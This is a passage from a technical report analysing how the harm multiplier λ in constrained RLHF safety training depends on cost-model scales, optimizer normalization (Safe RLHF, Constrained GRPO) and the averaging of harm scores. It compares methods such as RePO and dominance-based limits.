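A real model can be far more sensitive to an offset. Chittepu and colleagues computed λ for Llama-3.2-3B at a series of budgets, keeping the reward and cost models fixed. λ was 0.605 at their chosen budget of −4, 1.662 at −4.25 and 17.373 at −4.5. At −5, no policy available to their method met the limit. By the offset rule, scoring every response half a point higher while keeping the budget at −4 would have raised the multiplier from 0.6 to 17.4. Scoring every response a full point lower would have reduced it to zero, because that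 is equivalent to a budget of −3, which the unconstrained model met with its average cost of −3.5.

Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the budget as a margin, the number of points by which the trained model must be safer than the starting model. An offset raises both models' average costs equally, so it cancels in the comparison, even if it varies between prompts. In the example, a margin of zero gives 50% full answers and λ = 1 whether or not the costs rise by 0.5. The margin is still in points, so it has to change when the scores are rescaled. It also doesn't use the meaning that safety labels give to a score of zero, so a small improvement on a very harmful starting model can meet the margin and leave most responses unsafe.

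### Safe RLHF's three rounds

Dai and colleagues used a new cost model in each of their three rounds, with budgets of 0, −3 and −3 and starting multipliers of 1, 0.5 and 1. Because the cost models may differ in scale, we can't safely conclude from these numbers that the limit became stricter after the first round and then stayed the same, or that the first and third rounds began with the same weight on harm.

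The strictness of a budget of −3 depends on the spread of the scores, unlike that of a budget of 0. If the third cost model spread its scores twice as widely as the second, a budget of −3 in the third round would equal −1.5 on the second round's scale, so the limit would be looser even though the setting had not changed.

The starting multipliers are in reward points per cost point, and the size of both kinds of point may have changed between rounds. Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models in each round, and after the first round they raised the penalty on large scores from 0 to 0.01 for both. If the penalty shrank both scales by the same factor, the two effects on λ would cancel, provided that β shrank too. But they kept β at 0.1 throughout. The reference model for the KL penalty also changed, because each later round started from the model trained in the previous one.

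A starting value matters less if λ has time to forget it. Apart from a normalization inside the optimizer, the rule that adjusts λ treats changes of unit correctly:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar{c} - b),$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the recent average cost and α is a step size. Stretching the costs and the budget by $a$ and dividing λ by $a$ leaves the last term unchanged. Every later value of λ is then also smaller by the factor $a$, provided that the starting value was. A plain rule that adds a fixed multiple of the excess cost to λ lacks this property. Tripling the scores would triple its steps while cutting the target to a third, so λ would move nine times as fast relative to where it has to go.

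But Dai and colleagues had no common scale for choosing the starting multipliers, and they raised α from 0.01 to 0.04 after the first round. Training made only three or four passes over the data, so the final multipliers may still reflect these choices.

The same caution applies to the fixed weights that the paper compared with the adjusted λ: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The sweep was wide on any scale, since the largest weight is 10,000 times the smallest. But the finding that weights of 1 and 2 worked better than the others holds only for that pair of reward and cost models. If the cost scores had been ten times as large, weights of 0.1 and 0.2 would have produced the same two models, and the sweep would have missed both because it tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.5. A weight of 1 copied from the paper is therefore arbitrary when applied to other models.

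To compare the models from different rounds, Dai and colleagues trained a separate "unified" cost model on a balanced mix of data from all three rounds and used it to score every model's responses. This puts the trained models on one scale, but each multiplier still depends on the scale of the cost model used in its own round.

### Comparing multipliers across papers and kinds of harm

Du and colleagues compare several methods whose multipliers look similar. They run their own method with λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and PECAN, a method by Huang and colleagues, at λ = 3.2. A third method, SACPO, uses β/λ = 0.025, which means λ = 4 at β = 0.1. The comparison of the resulting models is sound because the same reward and cost models score all of their responses, but the multipliers do not show which method weighted harm most heavily.

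PECAN, for example, has no cost model. It trains one language model on safety comparisons and measures the safety of a response by how much more likely that model is to give it than the starting model:

$$\text{safety score} = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

In theory, this score has the same unit as a cost model fitted to the same comparisons, because both methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, but in practice the two fit human choices imperfectly and to different degrees. When Huang and colleagues compared predicted choices with human ones, the probabilities from the Beaver reward and cost models were more accurate overall than those from PECAN's scores. One point therefore corresponds to a different level of agreement on each scale, and 3.2 on one has no known equivalent on the other.

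Budgets are just as hard to compare. Du and colleagues tried budgets between 1.4 and 1.6 on the scale of the unified Beaver cost model, then scored the trained models with the first-round cost model. Loosening the budget by 0.2 points on the unified scale raised the average cost by 8.1 points on the first-round scale, from −2.5 to 5.6. The two scales probably do not differ by a factor of 40. The runs lasted about 20 training steps and the test prompts may have differed from the training prompts, so much of the gap could come from the training or the prompts. Still, no one could have predicted an 8.1-point rise from the 0.2-point change in budget alone.

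The same problem arises when a single training run covers different kinds of harm. The method of Huang and colleagues allows several safety constraints at once, each with its own multiplier, although their experiments use only one. Suppose a developer trains separate cost models for privacy violations and for incitement to violence, and gets multipliers of 2 and 0.5. The two cost models may use different units, so these multipliers don't show that the language model gives up four times as much helpfulness to protect privacy. If annotators disagree more about privacy, its cost model will have smaller gaps between scores, which is enough to make its multiplier larger. Multiplying the privacy scores and their budget by four would make the two multipliers equal and leave the language model unchanged.

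### Comparisons that remain valid

Multipliers are comparable when the reward model, cost model, β, starting model and prompts all stay the same. Huang and colleagues kept these fixed while varying λ. Using 128 responses from the starting model to each of 1,000 prompts, they calculated the safety margin each λ should produce, then trained a model at each value to check.

| λ | Predicted safety margin | Measured margin (95% interval) |
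|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

For six of the eight values tested, the prediction fell within the interval, and for the other two the trained model scored slightly safer than predicted. At λ = 0.10, the model became less safe than before training.

Because everything else is fixed, the ratios between these multipliers are meaningful. At a margin of 5.39, one more point of safety requires giving up 1.6 times as much reward, net of the KL penalty, as it does at 4.54. Stretching the cost scale would change both multipliers but leave the ratio at 1.6. The same reasoning would apply to two kinds of harm if their scores shared a scale.

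The multiplier's effect on a particular choice also doesn't depend on the units of cost. For two responses to the same prompt whose costs differ by ΔC, the harm term multiplies the odds of the higher-cost one by $e^{-\lambda\Delta C/\beta}$. In the two-answer example with the original costs and a budget of 0, this factor is $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. The model would give the full answer 88% of the time without the harm term and half the time with it. Tripling the costs raises ΔC from 2 to 6 but lowers λ from 1 to ⅓, so the factor stays the same. A developer who reported this factor for a published set of response pairs would tell readers more than one who reported only λ.

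Researchers can always compare the trained policies by having people label their responses or by scoring all the responses with one model. Safe RLHF showed in this way that harmful responses became rarer over three rounds, even though the multipliers from those rounds were not comparable.

### Is this any different from a currency?

Every price depends on a unit. A loaf of bread costs more yen than dollars, but its price is meaningful in either currency. On this view, λ only needs to be reported with the reward and cost models it refers to.

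Multipliers learned with the same frozen reward and cost models are comparable. Multipliers from different cost models can also be compared if the models' scores differ by a consistent ratio. For example, if two cost models score the same responses and the gaps between one model's scores are always about 1.8 times the gaps between the other's, then 1.8 is the conversion factor between their multipliers. This conversion fails if the ratio is different for insults than for instructions on making weapons. If the reward model has also changed, the multiplier λ needs a second conversion factor.

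Anyone can find out what 500 yen will buy, but nobody can look up how many injuries, frauds or leaked addresses correspond to one point of a raw harm score, because the training data contain only annotators' comparisons and labels. Two cost models can also disagree about which responses score zero, whereas owning no yen is the same as owning no dollars. Converting a multiplier from one cost model's points into another's therefore still gives a price in points, without showing how much harm a point represents.

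## How the optimizer changes the weight that harm receives

In the previous sections, the multiplier λ came from training that maximizes $R - \lambda C$ minus a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient β. In practice, optimizers also rescale these terms before updating the model, mainly to keep the step size steady. The λ in a training log can therefore differ from the effective multiplier, which is the relative weight on harm in the model update.

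### Safe RLHF divides the loss by 1 + λ

A large λ makes the combined score $R - \lambda C$ large, and large scores produce large updates. Dai and colleagues counter this by dividing the loss by $1+\lambda$. The weights on reward and cost become $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which add up to one. When λ rises from 1 to 9, the weight on cost rises only from 0.5 to 0.9, while the weight on reward falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The ratio between the two weights is still λ, so the division alone doesn't change how much reward it takes to offset a unit of cost.

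It does change how both compare with the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues split the penalty, subtracting half of it from the reward and adding the other half to the cost:

$$\hat{R} = R - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad \hat{C} = C + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Putting these into the divided objective gives

$$\frac{\hat{R} - \lambda\hat{C}}{1+\lambda} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\Big[R - \lambda C - \tfrac{\beta}{2}(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\Big].$$

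For a given λ, the factor in front of the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so this part of training maximizes the expression inside them. Measured in reward points, the KL coefficient is $\frac{\beta}{2}(1+\lambda)$. With Safe RLHF's β of 0.1, it is 0.05 at λ = 0, 0.1 at λ = 1 and 0.5 at λ = 9. As training puts more weight on harm, it also pulls the model harder towards its starting point. In the standard form that Chittepu and colleagues use, the coefficient stays at β, so the two methods match only at λ = 1.

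The two-answer prompt from the previous section shows the effect. The full answer has reward 2 and cost +1, and the cautious answer has reward 0 and cost −1. The starting model gives each answer half the time, and β = 1.

| Budget | Share of full answers | λ with KL coefficient β | λ with Safe RLHF's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 1.55 | 1.76 |
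| −0.9 | 5% | 2.47 | 6.58 |
| −0.97 | 1.5% | 3.09 | none |

Each row describes one trained model. Switching from the full answer to the cautious one always gives up one reward point per cost point, so at a budget of −0.9, only 1 of the 6.58 reflects lost helpfulness. The other 5.58 comes from the KL penalty. In the last row, no λ is large enough to meet the budget. As λ grows, the policy's log-odds against a response rise by at most 2/β per cost point, so in this example at least 1.8% of responses are still full answers. With β at 0.1, this limit would be ten times higher and would rarely matter.

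The division also means that multiplying the costs and the budget by some factor no longer divides λ by that factor. In the row for −0.9, tripling both lowers λ from 6.58 to 0.77, a factor of 8.6 instead of 3, because a smaller λ also weakens the pull towards the starting model. With more than two possible answers, this rescaling would also change the trained model.

Dai and colleagues also train the model to reproduce example answers from the Alpaca dataset, so that it doesn't lose general ability. They don't divide this term by $1+\lambda$, so its weight relative to reward grows with λ too. Its coefficient was 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, which is another reason not to compare the three multipliers.

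The division is common outside language models. OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, applies it in its Lagrangian version of PPO (proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that Safe RLHF also uses). The code logs λ before the division, so a reader could overestimate how much the penalty on harm has grown. When the logged value doubles from 5 to 10, the weight of harm in the update rises only from 0.83 to 0.91.

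### How quickly λ responds

As the previous section showed, Safe RLHF's rule for updating ln λ works the same way on any cost scale if the developer also rescales the starting λ. For small steps, the rule lowers 1/λ by approximately the step size α times the excess cost.

The plain update in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* changes λ directly and sets it to zero if the result is negative. The relative speed of this update grows with the square of the cost scale, so multiplying the cost scores by ten would make λ respond a hundred times as fast and could easily make it overshoot.

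The logarithmic update also has weaknesses. It is sensitive to the reward scale, since doubling the reward and β doubles both the target λ and the relative speed at which λ moves. It is also slow when λ is small. With the α of 0.04 from Safe RLHF's later rounds and an average cost one point over budget, λ takes about 225 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, but only about 13 to rise from 1 to 2. Finally, λ can never reach zero, which is the correct value when the budget doesn't bind. In that case, λ will still be small, positive and shrinking when training stops.

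### Normalizing within a group

PPO trains an extra model, the critic, to predict how well a response will score. The update depends on the advantage, which is how far the actual score exceeds the prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a very common method for training language models, does without the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

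$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Subtracting the average cancels any constant added to all scores for a prompt. Dividing by the spread cancels any stretching of the scale.

With both a reward and a cost, a developer can normalize in two ways. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compare them for training with a learned multiplier. One way is to combine the scores into $S = R - \lambda C$ and then normalize $S$. The other is to normalize reward and cost separately and then combine them:

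$$A_i^{\text{combine first}} = \frac{S_i - \bar{S}}{\sigma_S}, \qquad A_i^{\text{normalize first}} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R} - \lambda\,\frac{C_i - \bar{C}}{\sigma_C}.$$

To compare the two, Girgis and colleagues rewrite the combined version in terms of the separately normalized scores. The weight on normalized cost turns out to be

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_S},$$

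and the weight on normalized reward is $\sigma_R/\sigma_S$. They call $\tilde{\lambda}$ the effective multiplier. It depends on how much the responses in the group happen to differ, and on λ a second time through $\sigma_S$.

Suppose four responses to prompt A have rewards 3, 1, 3, 1 and costs 4, 4, 0, 0. Four responses to prompt B have the same rewards but costs 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0. λ is 0.5 for both prompts.

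| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of reward / cost | 1 / 2 | 1 / 0.2 |
| Combine first: weight on normalized reward / cost | 0.71 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.10 |
| Combine first: reward points per cost point | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Normalize first: weight on normalized reward / cost | 1 / 0.5 | 1 / 0.5 |
| Normalize first: reward points per cost point | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Combining reward and cost before normalizing gives cost seven times the weight on prompt A that it has on prompt B. Increasing λ to 2 on prompt A would raise the weight on cost only from 0.71 to 0.97 but cut the weight on reward from 0.71 to 0.24. Girgis and colleagues object to this coupling because increasing one multiplier also changes the weight on the reward and on every other constraint. Normalizing before combining avoids the problem.

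The rows in points per point instead favor combining reward and cost before normalizing. Within a prompt, combining first divides reward and cost by the same number, so a cost point is always worth λ reward points. Normalizing first changes that rate to $\lambda\,\sigma_R/\sigma_C$, which in the example is ten times as high on prompt B as on prompt A. On prompt A, the response with reward 3 and cost 4 has the same combined score as the one with reward 1 and cost 0, yet normalizing first gives them advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that normalizing first can in general give different advantages to responses with equal combined scores. It counts this as a benefit because the update retains information about each score. But for anyone who wants to read λ as a price, it means that training doesn't apply the stated trade-off.

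Combining reward and cost before normalizing preserves the stated price of harm only within a prompt. This method divides each group's combined scores by that group's own $\sigma_S$, so prompts whose responses have similar combined scores get too much weight. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO's average update therefore generally differs from the gradient of the original objective. If a KL penalty stays outside the division, its coefficient in reward points is $\beta\sigma_S$, so the pull towards the starting model varies by prompt, much as it varies with λ in Safe RLHF.

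### What Constrained GRPO found

Girgis and colleagues tested both orders on three tasks with yes/no costs that a program can check, so the results concern the arithmetic of the update, not the quality of a learned harm score. Their weights on reward and constraints add up to one, so with one constraint, a λ of 0.8 in their logs corresponds to a λ of 4 in this report.

In the simplest task, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. It was allowed to break each rule at a rate of up to 1%. When training combined the reward and cost signals before normalizing them, the learned multipliers stayed small, but both violation rates fell almost to zero early and stayed there. The effective weights were larger and much noisier than the logged weights, and at one point the weights on the goal and on lava swapped order. Normalizing first let the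 violation rates rise to their limits, and training was more stable over five runs. In a separate test with fixed weights, combining first cut lava visits almost to the minimum even with a lava weight of 0.01.

The formula for $\tilde{\lambda}$ may explain how such a small weight could have such a large effect. The agent earns a reward only at the goal, so in some groups every attempt gets the same reward. In those groups, if lava is the only cost, $\sigma_S$ equals $\lambda\sigma_C$ and the effective multiplier is exactly 1, whether λ is 0.01 or 100.

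The same thing can happen to the reward. On NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter model planned four-second trajectories under limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. When training combined the reward and costs before normalizing, the multiplier for staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the reward's weight fell almost to zero. Compliance still missed its target, while the car's progress, which is part of the reward, kept improving. If every trajectory in a group obeys all the limits, only reward differences remain, and normalizing restores them to full size however small the reward's weight. When training normalized the reward and costs before combining them, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps and progress declined along with its weight.

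Normalizing first also gave better results overall:

| Task and measure | Combine first | Normalize first | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM stage 1 (real scenes), score | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| NAVSIM stage 2 (synthetic scenes), score | 0.436 | 0.516 | 0.536 |
| GSM8K, 3B model, correct answers | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.642 |
| GSM8K, 7B model, correct answers | 0.731 | 0.887 | 0.891 |

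On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward was for short answers and correctness was a constraint. The 7B model trained by combining first wrote answers of 120 tokens, against 257 for the one trained by normalizing first, but fell well short of its 95% target for correctness. Girgis and colleagues report that every method met its targets on the training problems, so part of the gap may be due to how well the models generalized. PPO, which uses a critic instead of group normalization, did best on two of the four measures. The experiments are good evidence for normalizing first within GRPO, but weaker evidence for choosing GRPO over PPO.

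*SafeDojo* (2026) has since adopted separate normalization with a learned multiplier to train robots. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) combines the two approaches. It subtracts a λ-weighted penalty before normalizing and a second penalty for the same violation afterwards, so the two penalties are in different units.

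### A price in standard deviations

Separate normalization removes the arbitrary scale of the cost model. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that stretching or shifting any of the scores doesn't change the order of the advantages. But λ then sets how many standard deviations of reward training will give up to reduce cost by one standard deviation, with both measured within a group of responses from the current model. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective.

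In an extreme case, λ settles at the same value whatever the correct price is. The first section's example had a detailed answer (reward 3, cost 2) and a refusal (reward 1, cost −2), and the price without a KL penalty was 0.5. In any group that contains both answers, the normalized reward and the normalized cost are identical, because each only indicates which answer the model gave. The advantage is then $(1-\lambda)$ times the normalized reward. Training favors the detailed answer if λ is below 1 and the refusal if λ is above 1, so λ has to settle at 1 to meet a budget between the two costs. If the detailed answer had a reward of 21 instead of 3, the correct price would be 5, but λ would still settle at 1. Real groups are more varied, but they get closer to this case as helpfulness and harm become more strongly correlated within them.

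The weight on harm also changes during training. With a yes/no cost, the normalized gap between a violation and a compliant response is $1/\sigma_C$, which is 2.0 when 8 of 16 responses break the rule and 4.1 when only one does. Each remaining violation therefore gets about twice the weight it had before, even if λ hasn't changed. Rewards also change at different speeds. In a tool-use task that *SAW* (2026) tracked, the correctness reward soon levelled off while the format reward kept changing.

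A small spread in scores can also be mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by the spread makes the minimum noise in a prompt's update inversely proportional to the variance of its scores. If all responses to a harmless question are about equally safe, their differences in cost may be mostly the cost model's errors, and normalization gives these errors the same weight as real differences in harm.

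Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Combining the rewards before normalizing them let readability dominate, because its scores varied more. Text in the wrong language also scored high on readability, and the share of translations that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. With their method, which normalizes each reward separately, the share was 5.6%. The method gives every objective the same weight, which they say can be a problem when objectives differ in priority, as with safety and style.

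Weighting rewards after normalizing them doesn't guarantee the intended priorities. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) normalizes each reward within the group, weights the results and then normalizes again over the whole batch. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model to solve mathematics problems correctly within a length limit and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On a set of competition problems, the first two reductions changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only the last had a clear effect. They explain that the length limit is much easier to learn than correct mathematics, so the model satisfies it over a wide range of weights. A normalized weight on harm could similarly fail to reflect the intended priority if refusing is easier to learn than answering safely.

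Developers could subtract the group average without dividing, so that λ would apply to raw scores on every prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) takes this approach after finding that division shifts the mix of answers training settles on by up to 0.19. But the scales of the scores then matter again. When Liu and colleagues removed the division from ordinary GRPO in a tool-use task, a 1.5B model never learned the required format, which it had followed 76% of the time with division.

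Freezing the scale partly avoids both problems. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) measures each reward's average and spread once on a reference set and uses those values throughout training. Ichihara and colleagues found the same approach nearly as good as normalizing within each group, but they warn that the right values differ between kinds of text. With a frozen reward spread of 2 and a frozen cost spread of 4, a logged λ of 0.6 means 0.3 reward points per cost point on every prompt and at every step.

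## What happens when harm scores are averaged across prompts

Safe RLHF caps the average harm score over all prompts. Averaging treats scores as amounts, so ten points below zero on one prompt cancel ten points above zero on another, even if the units are fixed and the optimizer applies λ as logged. Annotators' comparisons and labels don't show how much safety on one prompt makes up for harm on another.

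The problem is worst for very low scores. If safety labels were the only data, a score of −5 would mean that 99.3% of annotators would call the response safe, and −10 would mean 99.995%. The two responses are about equally harmless, yet lowering one response's score from −5 to −10 lets another's rise from 0 to +5 without changing the average. At +5, 99.3% of annotators would call the response unsafe. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with rewards. A response that beats a good reference answer 99.9% of the time scores 2.3 points higher than one that beats it 99% of the time. At β = 1, that gap multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by ten, although a person would see little difference between them.

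A developer could also loosen the limit on dangerous prompts by adding harmless ones. Dai and colleagues trained on a mix of dangerous prompts and prompts unrelated to safety. If half the prompts are harmless and their answers score −8, the answers to the other half can average +8 under a budget of 0. If only a fifth are harmless, the rest can average no more than +2.

This problem is milder in other areas of reinforcement learning because costs there usually can't go below zero. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a simulated robot that incurs no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but under that budget at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100. There is no such limit when harm scores can go below zero, because low enough scores on some answers can offset any number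 of harmful ones.

### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in the average. In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a budget of 0 although the second answer is unsafe.

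Peng and colleagues tested how this affects training by choosing sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost started above zero, near zero or below zero. On the last set, the model was within budget from the start, yet the cost model scored nearly half of its responses as unsafe. The budget doesn't bind in this case, so λ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness instead of making those responses safe. Late in training, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under the method they propose. A low λ in such a run would show only that the safe responses had low enough scores to offset the unsafe ones.

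Greater statistical certainty about the average harm score wouldn't stop low scores on some prompts from offsetting high scores on others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires strong evidence that the average is within budget, but still allows this offsetting.

### Counting only positive scores

The remedy of Peng and colleagues, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with

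$$C^+(y,x) = \max\{C(y,x),\, 0\}$$

and requires the average of $C^+$ to be zero. Costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. During training, RePO splits each batch at zero. Responses at or below zero receive updates for helpfulness alone, while those above zero receive updates that combine reward and cost.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO on two starting models. They used the Beaver models from Safe RLHF's first round to compute rewards and costs, both in RePO's training and in the evaluation. They also used GPT-4o to evaluate safety, mostly on other prompts.

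| Starting model and method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
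| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost seven points below the budget of 0, yet nearly a quarter of its answers scored as unsafe. Peng and colleagues kept λ at or above 1 in that run, so training continued to penalize cost after the average was within budget. This probably helped push the average so far down.

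RePO had the highest share of safe answers on both models, according to both judges. Some of the gain in safety may come from differences other than the $C^+$ rule, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of that rule alone. In the Llama experiment, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's, and RePO multiplied the reward part of the update by 0.05, a step that isn't in the listed settings for Safe RLHF.

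RePO's λ is not a price, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. The shadow-price argument needs a policy that is strictly inside the limit, and no policy can have an average $C^+$ below zero. RePO instead updates λ by

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \min\{\lambda + \alpha\,\overline{C^+},\; \lambda_{\max}\},$$

where $\overline{C^+}$ is the batch average and α a step size. λ can only rise. With a KL penalty, no finite λ removes unsafe answers completely, so λ keeps growing until it reaches the cap, which was 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama. Its final value is a running total of past violations, cut off at a number that the developer chose. Allowing a small positive average of $C^+$ would make a true multiplier possible again, though still one in reward points per cost point.

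The zero point also matters more under RePO, which penalizes only answers that score above zero. Adding a constant to every score therefore changes which answers are penalized, as well as tightening the budget. A harmful answer that scores −0.1 gets no penalty, however high λ rises. The harmless lock-picking answer from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* has a cost of 0.80, so it gets a penalty that grows with λ and that no other answer can offset.

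Wang and colleagues proposed a smoother rule that would soften this. Applied to costs with a zero point, it replaces $C$ with $\log(1+e^C)$, which is 5.007 at +5, 0.69 at 0 and 0.00005 at −10. Very safe answers earn almost no extra credit, and the penalty changes smoothly around zero. For harmlessness, they measure scores relative to a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that", which gives each prompt its own zero point without safety labels.

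Both rules still add up the scores of unsafe answers. Under RePO, ten answers at +1 count as much as one at +10. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in simulated control tasks by clipping each episode's cost at the budget. The spacing of scores above the limit then no longer matters, but a small violation counts as much as a catastrophic one.

### Stretching the scores of safe answers

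Safety compensation also makes λ depend on how far apart the cost model's scores for safe answers are. Suppose a developer multiplies every negative cost by $a > 1$ and leaves the positive ones alone. The order of the responses and every safe/unsafe verdict stay the same, but the average cost falls for any policy that gives some safe answers. Every policy that met the budget still meets it, and some that exceeded it no longer do.

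The two-answer prompt from earlier sections illustrates the effect on λ. Its full answer has a reward two points higher than its cautious one. Suppose there is also one baking question for every five of these prompts, and its only possible answer has a cost of −1. The budget is 0 and β = 1.

| Safe scores multiplied by | Cost of full / cautious / baking answer | Full answers to the dangerous prompt | λ |
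|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 / −1 / −1 | 60% | 0.80 |
| 2 | +1 / −2 / −2 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 3 | +1 / −3 / −3 | 88% | 0 |

The full answer is unsafe in every row. Tripling only the safe scores makes the full answer much more common and lowers λ, the learned price of harm, to zero, because the budget no longer binds. Tripling all the scores would have divided λ by three and left the policy unchanged.

Stretching the safe scores cannot raise the optimal λ. If λ stayed the same, stretching would shift probability from unsafe answers to very safe answers to the same prompt. Positive costs would then add less to the average and negative costs would subtract more, so the average would fall. The optimal λ must therefore be lower, unless it is already zero.

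Economists have had the same argument about happiness surveys, which ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Researchers then compare the average happiness of groups. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2014) points out that these answers only rank people. In one of its examples, more people in group B than in group A are very happy, and slightly fewer are not too happy. A standard model gives B a higher average but also a wider spread. Stretching all happiness levels below a cutoff by a large enough factor gives A the higher average, and the new scale fits the survey answers equally well.

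Harm scores contain somewhat more information than this, because the gaps between them reflect how much annotators agree. Stretching the safe scores would therefore usually worsen the fit to the comparisons. But human judgments set no lower limit on the score of an answer that everyone calls safe, so they least constrain the scores that do most of the offsetting.

### Comparing whole distributions

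Bond and Lang note that the ranking of averages stays the same under every order-preserving change of scale only when one distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over the other. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) bases a different safety limit, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), on this kind of dominance.

Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of a policy's responses do not exceed. At $q = 0.9$, for example, 90% of responses cost no more than $Q_\pi(0.9)$. The starting model's costs dominate the trained model's if

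$$Q_{\pi}(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q) \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Equivalently, for any cost threshold, the trained model has no larger a share of responses above it than the comparison model does. If the two lists of costs are equally long, one can check this by sorting both from lowest to highest and confirming that the trained model's cost is no higher at any rank.

Applying any strictly increasing function $g$ to every cost keeps the costs in the same order, so the cost at each rank changes from $Q(q)$ to $g(Q(q))$. Therefore $g(Q_\pi(q)) \le g(Q_{\text{ref}}(q))$ holds exactly when $Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ does. Stretching the safe scores, squeezing the unsafe ones or moving the zero point does not change the result of the comparison.

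However, the function has to be the same for all prompts. RAD pools the costs from every prompt, so adding different constants to different prompts can change the result. Dominance is also relative to the starting model. If nearly half of the starting model's answers are unsafe, a trained model can have just as many unsafe answers and still pass. A newly safe answer to one prompt can also offset a newly harmful answer to another.

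Strict dominance is hard to train for, so RAD uses a looser condition that adds up the gaps where the trained model is better:

$$\int_0^1 \big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)^+ dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

Chittepu and colleagues set κ to 10. κ is measured in cost points, so doubling every score halves the actual improvement it requires. The spacing of scores matters here too, as shown by the made-up models below, which each have four equally common costs.

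| Model | Sorted costs | Average cost | Dominated by starting model | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −10, −5, 5, 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Fewer unsafe answers | −12, −8, −2, 4 | −4.5 | yes | 4.5 |
| Safe answers pushed lower | −30, −25, 5, 10 | −10 | yes | 10 |
| Safe answers lower, worst answer worse | −30, −25, 5, 15 | −8.75 | no | 10 |

The model with fewer unsafe answers fails the threshold of 10. Both models whose only improvement was lower scores on safe answers pass. One of them passes even though its worst answer got worse, because the formula ignores gaps in the wrong direction. Multiplying all negative scores by five would raise the first model's sum from 4.5 to 11.5, so it would pass with the same answers.

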